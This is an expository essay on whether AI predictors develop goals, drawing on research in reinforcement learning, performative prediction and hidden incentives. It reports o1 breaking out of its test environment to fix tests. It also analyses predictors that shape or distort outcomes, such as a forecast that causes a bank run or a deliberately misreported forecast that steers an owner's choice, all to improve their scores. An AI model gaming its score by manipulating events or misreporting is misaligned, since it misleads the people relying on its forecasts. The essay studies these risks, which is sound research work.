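The standard answer is that surprise depends on what the animal expects. Evolution has given animals a model in which they are usually fed, warm and moving around. Suppose an animal assigns a probability of 0.95 to being fed and 0.05 to being hungry. Its surprise is then 0.05 when it is fed and 3.0 when it is hungry. In the dark room it is nearly always hungry, so its average surprise is close to 3.0. Looking for food lowers the average to about 0.93 if it succeeds 70% of the time, so the animal leaves the room. In Friston's full theory, the animal also favours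 actions likely to provide information, which is another reason to leave.

This answers the problem, but only by relying on a strange kind of prediction. After a few weeks in the dark room, a good forecaster would expect to be hungry. If the animal gave hunger a probability of 0.98 and was hungry 98% of the time, its average surprise would be only about 0.1, and it would have no reason to leave. To keep looking for food, it has to keep "expecting" to be fed, whatever the evidence.

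The mathematics makes the difference clear. Write p̃(o) for these fixed expectations, and P(o | a) for the animal's honest forecast of what it will sense if it does a. Leaving aside the value of information, the action with the lowest expected surprise is the one with the highest value of

Σₒ P(o | a) · ln p̃(o)

This is the formula for the workshop machine, with ln p̃(o) as the utility function. The theory therefore still contains a forecast of what will actually happen and a separate ranking of outcomes, although both are called predictions. An animal like this has preferences, at least about what it will sense, because some of its expectations are fixed and it acts to fulfil them. But when a predictor trained on records is wrong, training changes the forecast.

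In a more recent proposal, goals resemble beliefs but aren't necessarily the same thing. *On Goal-Models*, published by the AI researcher Richard Ngo in February 2026, suggests thinking of an agent's goal as a goal-model instead of a utility function. A goal-model is the same type of thing as a world model, but represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world model is.

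Ngo describes utility functions as global but shallow, because they score every possible world, usually by simple features such as how much people consume. He considers goal-models local but deep. An architect may know in great detail how the parts of her ideal cathedral should fit together, yet have no idea whether a 30% chance of one flawed cathedral is better than a 60% chance of another. She can still tell which changes would bring the building closer to her ideal. Ngo compares this to a rocket that stays on course by correcting its path, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. He thinks steering this way works best when the agent is already close to the goal. A schoolboy who wants to run a large company is still far from his, so he has to choose between plans first.

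If Ngo is right, it might be fairly easy to add a goal late in development. A predictor that can represent a warehouse full of paperclips already has something that could serve as a goal-model, and engineers would have to make the machine steer towards it. But a predictor can represent the warehouse without steering towards it, just as a historian can picture a famine in detail without wanting one. Ngo's account doesn't imply that every world model comes with a goal, because a goal also requires a difference between how things are and how the agent wants them to be.

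One reader of Ngo's post described a system that gets closer to acting by prediction alone. A decision transformer is a predictor trained on records of agents, such as people playing video games. To use it, someone specifies that the player eventually wins, has the system predict the player's next action, and carries out that action. The system often plays reasonably well, even though it has no utility function and its beliefs stay fixed.

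It also has characteristic faults. Suppose workshop operators started the old press on 90% of nights and met their target on half of them. On the other 10% of nights they started the new press and met the target 80% of the time. Someone tells the predictor that tonight's operator met the target and asks which press he started. By Bayes' rule,

P(old | target) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.85

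A machine that acts on samples from this forecast will start the old press 85% of the time, although the new one is more likely to meet the target. It does what a successful operator probably did, which isn't always what works best. The goal of meeting the target is part of the question, and disappears when someone asks a different question. This preference depends on the input, which porby's definition of goal agnosticism allows.

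### A search process inside the predictor

Even if nobody builds a goal into a predictor, training might produce one. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues called a learned part or system a "mesa-optimiser" if it searches for options that score well by some objective. That objective comes out of training but need not match the training objective. Here "goal" means an internal target that the system uses to make choices.

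Prediction might require search. For example, a network can't predict a chess master's moves very well without finding good moves. Yudkowsky gave a harder example in his reply to Karnofsky. Researchers took about fifteen years to prove that some positions of the Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves to solve, and another fifteen to find a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. An AI that could outdo such results would have to do original research. The same seems true of a predictor that could forecast the results of research nobody has done yet.

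Search might also help a predictor choose which calculations to run. A very capable predictor's world model may be much too large to run in full for every question. Tonight's jam, for example, depends on the wire and the humidity, and hardly at all on who wins the football. The network has to find the relevant calculations, and training might give it a general procedure for doing so.

These two kinds of search would have very different targets. In a search for chess moves, the target comes from the player the network is predicting. As with janus's simulated characters, this doesn't make it the network's own goal. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues that goal-seeking in a model's output doesn't show that the model has learned to value those goals.

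A search for useful calculations is a more plausible source of a lasting goal, because the predictor would use it on every input. Its target could be something like reducing the forecast's uncertainty with as little computation as possible. As with the humidity tests, this target concerns what happens inside the machine. It would become a preference about the outside world only if the search began to use outside events to reach the target, for example by making tomorrow's questions easier, and training on fixed records wouldn't reward that.

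Gwern mentions that a planner inside a tool might, while planning how to plan, discover drives useful for almost any goal, such as acquiring resources. He considered this mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. But goals are most likely to belong to the character rather than the model when the model is imitating an agent.

The page *Aren't AIs just tools?* on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. But OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to solve problems, so the example is better evidence about training for results than about training for prediction.

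If researchers found a search process inside a predictor, they would still need to know whether its target stays the same when the input changes before concluding that the predictor has a goal of its own. They could train a small network to predict two kinds of chess player, one trying to win and the other trying to lose, and then alter the part of the network that seems to contain the target. If this changed only the forecasts for players trying to win, the target would depend on the input. If it changed the forecasts for both kinds of player in the same direction, the network might have a lasting preference of its own. This experiment would fit Rajcic and Søgaard's call for researchers to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulation and to rely less on explanations that treat machines like people. But like the test for biased forecasts, it could miss a target that matters only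 on inputs nobody has tried.

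## What it costs to learn before the goal is known

A machine that knows it will make paperclips can study the factory's presses and ignore its canteen, but one that has no goal yet may have to study both. If this extra learning took so much effort that it was impractical, people would have to choose the goal first, and the claim that a goal must be built in throughout development would be nearly right. Millidge argued informally that flexibility takes a lot of resources. Researchers in reinforcement learning have since calculated how much extra experience a learner needs if it finds out its goal only at the end.

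### Exploring without a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the learner acts in its environment for a number of episodes and records what happens, without receiving any reward. In the planning phase, it learns what the reward is and must work out a good policy from its records alone, without acting again. The records have to be good enough for every possible reward, including one that an opponent picks to exploit gaps in them.

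The difficulty depends on the number of states S (the situations the learner can be in), the number of actions A, and the number of steps H in an episode. Suppose the paperclip workshop has ten levels of wire, ten levels of stock and ten conditions of the presses, which makes 1,000 states. An episode is one night with 20 decisions, each with ten options. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the maximum for a night is 20. The final policy may fall short of the best one by up to ε, set here at 0.2, or 1% of the maximum.

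Random actions would rarely reach some states, so the algorithm that Jin and colleagues propose sets its own rewards. For each state and step, it assigns a reward of 1 to being in that state at that step and 0 to everything else. It then runs an ordinary reinforcement learner to find policies that reach the state as often as possible. After doing this for every state and step, it collects its records by picking one of these policies at random for each episode.

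In the planning phase, the algorithm estimates probabilities by counting. If the machine ran a press 150 times in some state and the press jammed 30 times, the estimate is 20%. A standard planner then combines these estimates with whatever reward it is given. The algorithm can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because they hardly affect the total reward. In the workshop, these are the states that no policy reaches with a probability above about one in four million.

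This learner has no final goal while it explores, but it pursues 20,000 temporary ones, some of which are to get the presses into their worst possible condition. That would be costly in a real workshop, though it is harmless in a simulation. Reward-free exploration therefore supports the claim that a goal can come late, but the explorer is not a goal-free predictor like one that learns from records somebody else made.

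Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs at most about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. They also prove that no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about H²S²A/ε². A learner that knows its reward from the start needs only about H²SA/ε². The last two figures differ by a factor of S, so a learner in an environment with 1,000 states needs about 1,000 times as many episodes if it must be ready for any goal.

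To see where this factor comes from, suppose a machine drops each paperclip into one of 1,000 bins, with nearly equal probabilities. If the learner knows that only the first 500 bins count, it only needs to estimate the chance of hitting those bins. Getting within 0.05 takes on the order of 1/0.05², or 400, tries. If any set of bins might turn out to count, the learner's estimates must be within 0.05 for every set, which takes on the order of 400,000 tries. The proof of the lower bound builds a large problem out of many states like this one.

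The upper bound leaves out a term, S⁴AH⁷/ε, that is about 80 million times as large as the main term in the workshop example. With that term included, the upper bound for this algorithm is far above the lower bound for a problem of this size, and the two are close only when ε is extremely small. Later algorithms have better guarantees.

### When the goal comes from a list

Hardly anyone needs a machine that is ready for every conceivable goal, because most possible rewards are meaningless, such as one given only in states 3, 17 and 802. Jin and colleagues left open whether the factor of S would disappear if the reward were fixed in advance but hidden from the learner.

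Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that must be ready for N goals. Their algorithm, UCBZero, gives every action in every state a bonus that shrinks each time the learner tries it, and the learner chooses actions with the largest estimated total bonus. They prove that about log(N)·H⁵SA/ε² episodes are enough and that at least about log(N)·H²SA/ε² are necessary. The number of episodes now grows only in proportion to S, and only logarithmically with N. For a million goals, the natural logarithm of N is about 14, whereas training for each goal separately would multiply the number of episodes by a million.

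The table gives the minimum number of episodes in each case, ignoring constants.

| What the learner must be ready for | Minimum episodes | Workshop example |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, known from the start | H²SA/ε² | 100 million |
| Any of a million goals, revealed later | log(N)·H²SA/ε² | 1.4 billion |
| Any goal at all, revealed later | H²S²A/ε² | 100 billion |

The last two rows are consistent. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to mark each of the 1,000 states as good or bad, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 693, so a learner that prepares for all of them is back to a factor of roughly S.

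The algorithm in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) needs even fewer episodes, about H³SA/ε², if ε is small enough and the list of goals isn't exponentially long. In the problems the paper studies, where probabilities can change from one step to the next, a learner that knows its goal from the start can't do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) makes a similar claim for linear problems, in which the probabilities depend in a simple way on known features of each state and action.

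These results count against the claim that an AI's goal must be built in throughout its development. UCBZero uses the number of goals while it explores, but not the list of them, so builders who allow for a million goals will collect enough records to cover making paperclips as one of them, even if they never thought of it. The goals must be fixed independently of the records, because someone who picks a goal to exploit gaps in the records is in effect choosing from a much longer list.

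But the bounds are for the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Suppose 990 of the workshop's states differ only in what is happening in the canteen. Someone who knows this, and knows that the goal is paperclips, can build a machine that ignores those differences and so might need only a hundredth of the experience. Most specialised machines benefit from ignoring irrelevant differences, which requires their designers to know something about the environment as well as the goal.

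### Preparing for many goals at once

A workshop with 1,000 states is also tiny. A camera with only 100 black-and-white pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different images, so a real machine can't visit every state and needs a network that generalises from the ones it has seen. Ideally, the machine also wouldn't have to plan from scratch for each new goal.

One approach starts with the successor representation. Write M(s, a, s′) for the number of future visits to state s′ that the machine should expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows some policy, with later visits counting for less. For any reward r, the value of the action under that policy is

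Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′)

Suppose that starting a press leads to the equivalent of 6 hours with the press running, 1 hour with it jammed and 3 hours with it idle. If the reward is 100 paperclips for each running hour, starting the press is worth 600. If the reward is instead minus the energy used, and the press uses 10 kWh per hour when running, 2 when jammed and 1 when idle, starting it is worth −65. Both calculations use the same numbers of hours.

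That calculation evaluates only one policy, and the best policy for making paperclips isn't the best for saving energy. Successor features deal with this by training a family of policies, as Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) explain in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* Each state has a few features, such as paperclips made and energy used, and the family has a policy for every set of weights on them. When someone supplies the goal "paperclips minus 20 times energy", the machine uses the policy with weights 1 and −20. No policy in the family exactly matches the goal of keeping the noise down, because noise isn't one of the features.

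Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier (2021) introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, don't need anyone to choose the features. A network learns two functions, F and B, each of which outputs a list of d numbers. A policy's label, z, is also a list of d numbers. Write ρ(s′) for how common state s′ is in the training data, and F · B for what you get by multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. Training adjusts F and B so that

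M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

where M now describes the policy labelled z. This policy always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Training uses many randomly chosen labels and no rewards.

When someone supplies a reward r, the machine averages r(s)B(s) over the states in its data and calls the result z_r. Substituting z_r into the formula for Q gives Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z_r) · z_r. The policy labelled z_r already maximises this quantity, so the machine can start acting on the new goal at once, with no planning or further training. Touati and Ollivier prove that if training is perfect, this policy is the best possible for any reward.

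This partly answers the argument that search needs guidance from the goal. F · z provides that guidance, and the network learned it for a huge family of goals before anyone picked one. The random labels are in effect made-up training goals, and making paperclips doesn't have to be one of them.

Perfect training is hard to achieve, though. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that the lists must contain at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. The workshop would need 10,000, and a robot whose position varies continuously would need infinitely many. With any shorter lists, the machine's estimates of value can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. When Zheng and colleagues trained the method on a problem with only three states, it hadn't settled on the right answer after 100,000 training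 steps. They suspect this is because F and the policies depend on each other.

Their simpler version learns F and B only for the policy that produced the data, then improves on that policy once. It averaged 645 on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, against 246 for the original. But on a set of cube-moving tasks it scored only 3, against 2 for the original and 30 for the best rival method.

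Touati and colleagues tested how much not knowing the goal during training lowered performance on 13 simulated control tasks. With good training data, forward-backward representations, which are learned without rewards, reached 85% of the score of a standard method that learned from the same data with the rewards included, a loss of about 15%. The scores that Zheng and colleagues report compare reward-free methods only with each other, so they don't measure this loss.

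The newest systems control humanoids. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) presents Meta Motivo, which learned from recordings of human movement. In simulation, it can imitate a motion, reach a pose or maximise a reward, and its developers report performance "competitive" with methods trained for each task. *BFM-Zero* (2025) extends the approach to a real humanoid robot, which also takes on new tasks without retraining. With *I-BFM* (2026), a humanoid can carry, push or kick objects in response to rewards supplied after training.

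These robots were not trained on the tasks' rewards, but their developers did choose the data. Recordings of human movement favour human-like behaviour, and the data for *I-BFM* include people's interactions with objects. A robot trained only on recordings of people walking would probably be bad at handling boxes, whatever reward it was given. Better exploration can reduce the dependence on existing data. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) sends the learner where its forward-backward estimates are most uncertain, which lets it learn from less experience than other ways of exploring.

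### Models that learn only what the reward needs

Some successful AIs are built on the opposite principle. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a model with limited capacity shouldn't spend it on details that don't affect planning. To plan, an agent repeatedly updates its estimate of how good a situation is, using

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

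where v(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for some set of policies and some set of functions v, if they always give the same result for this update. They may otherwise describe quite different worlds.

Suppose a press makes either 400 red paperclips or 600 blue ones, with equal probability. If the goal is paperclips of any colour, a simpler model that leaves out colour and has the press always make 500 paperclips gives the right average. If the goal changes to red paperclips, the right average is 200, but the model can't produce that figure without information about colour.

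MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the best-known system of this kind. According to *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), MuZero learns to predict only future rewards, values and actions, then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. It is not trained to predict what the screen will look like. Leaving this out can save memory and computation, and the method works very well as long as the reward stays the same.

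*What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He, 2023) found that, even for the reward it was trained on, MuZero's model struggles to evaluate policies unlike those it has seen. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours actions for which the model is more accurate. A new goal would probably require the kind of unfamiliar policy that the model evaluates badly.

Among real designs, this one comes closest to having a goal built in throughout its development, because the reward shapes even the machine's model of the world. But as with the chess program, the programmers could change the reward and retrain the machine without redesigning anything.

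The saving also shrinks as the number of goals grows. A model used for making both paperclips in general and red ones in particular has to represent colour. A model that must give the right update for every possible function v and every policy has to match the real probabilities exactly. A model for a general-purpose machine is therefore likely to contain much of what a goal-free predictor would have learned.

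### World models inside general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a formal version of this observation. Their agent receives a goal as input and chooses actions based on it. A goal can be a sequence, such as "refill the wire, then run the press twice without a jam", and it can offer alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent is competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

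The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities must stay the same over time, and the agent must not choose at random. Then anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can recover an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

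√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a press jams 20% of the time, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points of the truth. If n is 10,001, it is within 0.6 points.

The method offers the agent a choice between bets. Suppose the jam rate is 20%, and someone asks the agent either to press a green button and then have at most 10 jams in 100 runs, or to press a red button and then have more than 10. An agent that handles such goals perfectly will press red, because it should expect about 20 jams. The questioner repeats this with other thresholds in place of 10, and at 20 the agent switches to green. The questioner can infer the jam rate from the switch, even if nobody can find a number for it inside the agent.

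An agent that cares only about the next state may have no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of the best possible agent of this kind can reveal nothing about the probabilities. For example, an agent that only has to pick the action most likely to lead immediately to some state needs only a ranking of the actions. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that pursues a single goal, so it is compatible with MuZero's narrow model.

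Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. The extended theorem covers an agent that randomises only if it comes closer to the best possible performance, with δ below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate.

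The recovered probabilities contain no preferences. Someone could take them from a robot that had never made a paperclip, as long as it was competent enough at its other goals, and give them to a planner that maximises paperclips. If all general machines will contain this knowledge, leaving paperclips out of the early stages of development can't prevent a paperclip maximiser, and people would have to keep the machine from being general.

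However, the theorem concerns the information in an agent's behaviour, and Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan. The knowledge might be spread through a tangle of habits of the kind Carlsmith describes, with no separate part that engineers could remove and reuse. They would then have to recover it one bet at a time, which is feasible with 20 states but not with 2¹⁰⁰. The theorem also shows only that a predictor can be derived from an agent that can pursue many goals, which gives no reason to think that a predictor must contain an agent.

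## Predictions that change what they predict

The argument that training doesn't reward a predictor for changing the world relied on records that no machine can alter. But people often want predictions about the future, and they act on them. A 2014 forecast projected that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. An online collection of cases, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, quotes a later account describing the forecast as a "call to arms" that helped trigger the international response. The forecast was far too high, perhaps partly because people took it seriously.

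A forecast can also help cause the event it predicts. If a bank's software rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about.

Let θ again stand for the numbers inside a predictor, ℓ(Z; θ) for its loss on an event Z, and D(θ) for the probabilities of different events once people have acted on its forecasts. The predictor's average loss is then its performative risk,

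PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

Since θ affects both the forecasts and the events, one predictor can have a lower loss than another for two reasons. It may forecast the same events better, or its forecasts may lead to events that are easier to predict.

A predictor is performatively optimal if no other predictor has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if, on the events that follow its forecasts, no other predictor has a lower loss, so retraining it on those events would leave it unchanged. Checking for stability requires only the events that happened. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that optimality also depends on what would have happened if people had used a different predictor.

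In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a predictor forecasts that a coin will land heads with probability ½ + θ, and the actual probability is ½ + μ + εθ, where ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the value that minimises average squared error is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast is 75%, which exactly matches the coin's chance of heads after the forecast has affected it. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. This forecast is further from the actual chance, but it makes the coin predictable enough that the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

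### A bank that fails because of a forecast

Financial panics can make the effect much larger. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives the example of a central bank that predicts a recession. Businesses then build fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely. Even an owner who understands self-fulfilling prophecies has good reason to build less, because she expects others to believe the prediction.

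Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's estimate of the risk that a bank will fail. If the published risk is below 50%, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and it has a 20% chance of failing. If the published risk is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank has a 98% chance of failing.

| Published risk | Chance that the bank fails | Average log loss | Published risk after retraining |
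|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 20% |
| 60% | 98% | 0.52 | 98% |
| 98% | 98% | 0.10 | 98% |

Forecasts of 20% and 98% are both accurate and stable when published. But the average loss is about 0.50 for 20% and 0.10 for 98%, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict, so only 98% is performatively optimal. If developers publish the forecasts of several predictors and keep the predictor with the lowest loss, they will keep one whose forecast ruins a bank that would probably have survived.

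An auditor who looked only at the forecasts and the outcomes wouldn't notice anything wrong, because about 98 of every 100 banks with a published risk of 98% would fail. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that the problem is general. It describes ways to find predictors that shape events and whose forecasts no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. It also discusses whether such forecasts are valuable.

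Some events have no stable forecast. Suppose an event will happen if its published probability is 50% or less, and won't happen otherwise. If developers publish 0%, the event happens, so they retrain and publish 100%. Then it doesn't happen, and they go back to 0%. Traffic forecasts can undermine themselves in a somewhat similar way, as Hardt (2026) notes in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, because drivers jam the route that the forecast recommends.

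### Which kinds of training reward influence

Write p for the published probability, q for the true probability, and L(p, q) for the average log loss. If q depends on p, a small change in p changes the loss by

dL/dp = ∂L/∂p + (∂L/∂q) · (dq/dp)

The first term on the right is the effect of forecasting the same events better or worse, and the second is the effect of changing the events. Training rewards influence if the training takes the second term into account, whether by calculation or by trial and error.

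The second term is zero for recorded data. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a language model produces reasoning and forecasts for prediction-market questions with known answers, and developers train it further on this output. The model works within a historical cutoff date, but its forecasts cannot change how the questions turned out.

Ordinary retraining leaves out the second term even when the forecasts influenced the events used for training. It takes the outcomes as given and moves the forecast towards them. In the bank example, a predictor that starts at 40% therefore moves to 20%, while one that starts at 60% moves to 98%. In the second case the bank probably fails, but only because of where the predictor started. Training never compared a world in which the bank fails with one in which it survives.

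Retraining can even lead to a high loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where methods for finding a stable predictor settle on the one with the highest performative risk. A procedure that steered events to make them easier to predict would be unlikely to end up with that predictor.

The same is true of many systems that learn continuously. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single predictor on the events that occurred. They prove that picking at random among the versions such an algorithm produces gives approximately stable predictions, however people respond to the forecasts. This holds even when there are sudden jumps, as in the bank example, or when no single forecast is stable. But stability doesn't imply that the algorithm finds the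 forecast with the lowest performative risk.

A predictor can have a large influence on what it predicts without being rewarded for that influence. In Hardt's example, a video platform shows a video more prominently the longer it expects people to watch. Suppose people watch for 10 minutes because of the video's quality, plus half a minute for every minute the platform predicts. If the first prediction is 0, retraining raises it to 10, 15, 17.5 and eventually 20 minutes, so the platform doubles the viewing time. If each predicted minute instead added a minute and a half, the predictions would grow without limit. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on big predictions stops this growth.

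Language models are now part of similar loops. Hardt extends his analysis to models trained partly on text they generated. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) discusses systems that influence which prompts and responses developers keep for further training. How developers update the model determines whether such a loop rewards it for shaping its future data.

Reinforcement learning on the score does include the second term. Suppose a learner tries publishing 20% and 98%, and its reward is minus the log loss. Its average reward is −0.50 for publishing 20% and −0.10 for publishing 98%. Training will make the learner more likely to publish 98%, even though it has no model of why 98% scores better.

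Selection has the same effect. Suppose ten newspapers use different predictors and readers move to the one with the best record. The newspapers that publish 98% will win readers, even if nobody intends the bank failures. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists economic competition as one way predictors could come to influence events to improve their scores. Another is for a predictor to search over possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Hudson adds that this could happen even after training only on historical data, if the predictor can then affect outcomes.

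### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested what selection does in practice. They call an incentive hidden when a learner could do better by changing its future data but behaves as if it couldn't. They examined whether changing the training procedure, but not the loss, can reveal a hidden incentive.

In their first test, a predictor has to guess two random numbers at each step. Both average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the predictor guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. The high guess adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error at the current step but removes all uncertainty about the first number at the next one.

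Ordinary gradient training almost never produced the high guess. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often made the high guess, because learners that made it had easier numbers to predict when the procedure compared them.

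The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the present round but loses a full point in the next. An agent that always defects averages −½, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to value only the present reward, so the agents should defect. Without selection, they almost always did. With selection, they often cooperated, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent.

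Selection had this effect without looking ahead. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is already receiving the benefits when the procedure measures its reward. Q-learning, a standard kind of reinforcement learning, could make a similar mistake without any selection. In three of five runs, agents that were supposed to ignore the future cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. They had mostly seen cooperation follow cooperation and defection follow defection, which made cooperating look better than it was.

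Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefits of its actions go to the learner that takes its place. In both tests, this brought the results close to those without selection, though the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and the shortest intervals.

They also simulated a news service. A small network predicted which article each user would click on, and the articles it promoted changed what users liked and which users came back. Selection for accuracy improved the predictions faster but also changed the audience more. Among networks that were more than 60% accurate, those from the selected populations caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without selection. Below 60%, they caused less. Context swapping didn't work well here.

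These are toy environments, and Krueger and colleagues built the opportunities for influence into them. We can't infer from the experiments how often a large forecasting system would find such opportunities. But they show that checking the loss function isn't enough, because the same loss led to different behaviour under a different training procedure.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski described the worry in a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic". As *Real-Life Examples* retells it, developers set up a forecasting system to maximise accuracy, and it ends up interfering with the world. If it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise. It may also push the world towards outcomes that are easy to forecast. The story illustrates this with the line "a boot stamping on a face forever is a nice reliable outcome", which borrows George Orwell's image of permanent tyranny.

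In another part of the story, people who bet on a prediction market can profit by betting on an unlikely event and then making it happen. Finally, a cluster of connections inside the machine starts to think strategically. Training keeps the cluster because it produces enough useful information, but it sometimes distorts the forecasts for its own purposes.

The story combines problems with different causes. A self-fulfilling forecast may just result from ordinary retraining, while a push towards predictable outcomes needs a search or selection process that takes the predictions' influence into account. The strategic cluster is more like the hidden goals that porby thought training would correct before they became dangerous.

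*Real-Life Examples* collects possible cases, many of them speculative. It suggests that confident forecasts of a Clinton victory in 2016 may have kept some of her supporters at home. It also quotes a paper on election polls, which argues that a pollster can always publish some prediction that will come true without changing who wins. But there may also be another that would come true only because it changes the winner, and a pollster who cares only about being right has no reason to prefer the first.

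### Remedies and their limits

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is meant to remove the incentive completely. Developers score the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose a random device locks away one forecast in a hundred until the outcome is known, and the bank has a 20% chance of failing when the newspaper publishes nothing. Among the locked-away forecasts, a forecast of 98% then has an average loss of about 3.1, compared with 0.50 for a forecast of 20%. Causing a bank run with a published forecast doesn't improve the score.

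The drawback is that the oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads the forecast, while its readers may need to know what will happen once they have read it. A government could learn from such an Ebola forecast how bad the epidemic will be if it ignores the forecast, but not how well its response will work. The oracle also learns slowly if only one real forecast in a hundred gets a score. And the method fails if the locked answer leaks, or if depositors panic when the newspaper leaves a blank space.

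In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) look for a better way to score forecasts that people read. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it is public. A proper scoring rule, such as log loss, rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence on the outcome. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest when forecasts do influence the outcome.

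In their own example, the probability of a bank run changes smoothly with the forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. But under log loss, a forecast of about 97% scores best, and it makes the probability of a run about 94%. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, using a squared-error score. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

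For events with two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as developers like, if they know a limit on how sharply outcomes respond to forecasts. But the rule has to penalize errors of the same size very differently depending on the probability. To keep the error below 0.01 when outcomes can change as much as the forecast does, it penalizes a small error near 67% about 130,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. A predictor trained this way might learn very little about probabilities near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

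A perfect rule for honesty wouldn't save the bank, because 20% and 98% are both honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues note that their rule for two outcomes still favours either the highest or the lowest honest forecast. They therefore also consider training methods that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the forecast, as ordinary retraining does. These methods can produce honest forecasts without favouring predictable events. Accidents such as the starting point determine which honest forecast they reach.

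Another approach is to ask what would happen after each possible action, which the paperclip workshop's planner also needs to know. But this gives the predictor a new way to improve its score by influencing which action is taken. Suppose the old press has a 50% chance of filling tonight's order and the new one has a 25% chance. The owner uses whichever press has the better forecast, and developers can score only the forecast for that press. If the predictor reports these chances, she uses the old press and the average log loss is 0.69. If it instead gives the old press only a 20% chance, she uses the new one and the average loss falls to 0.56.

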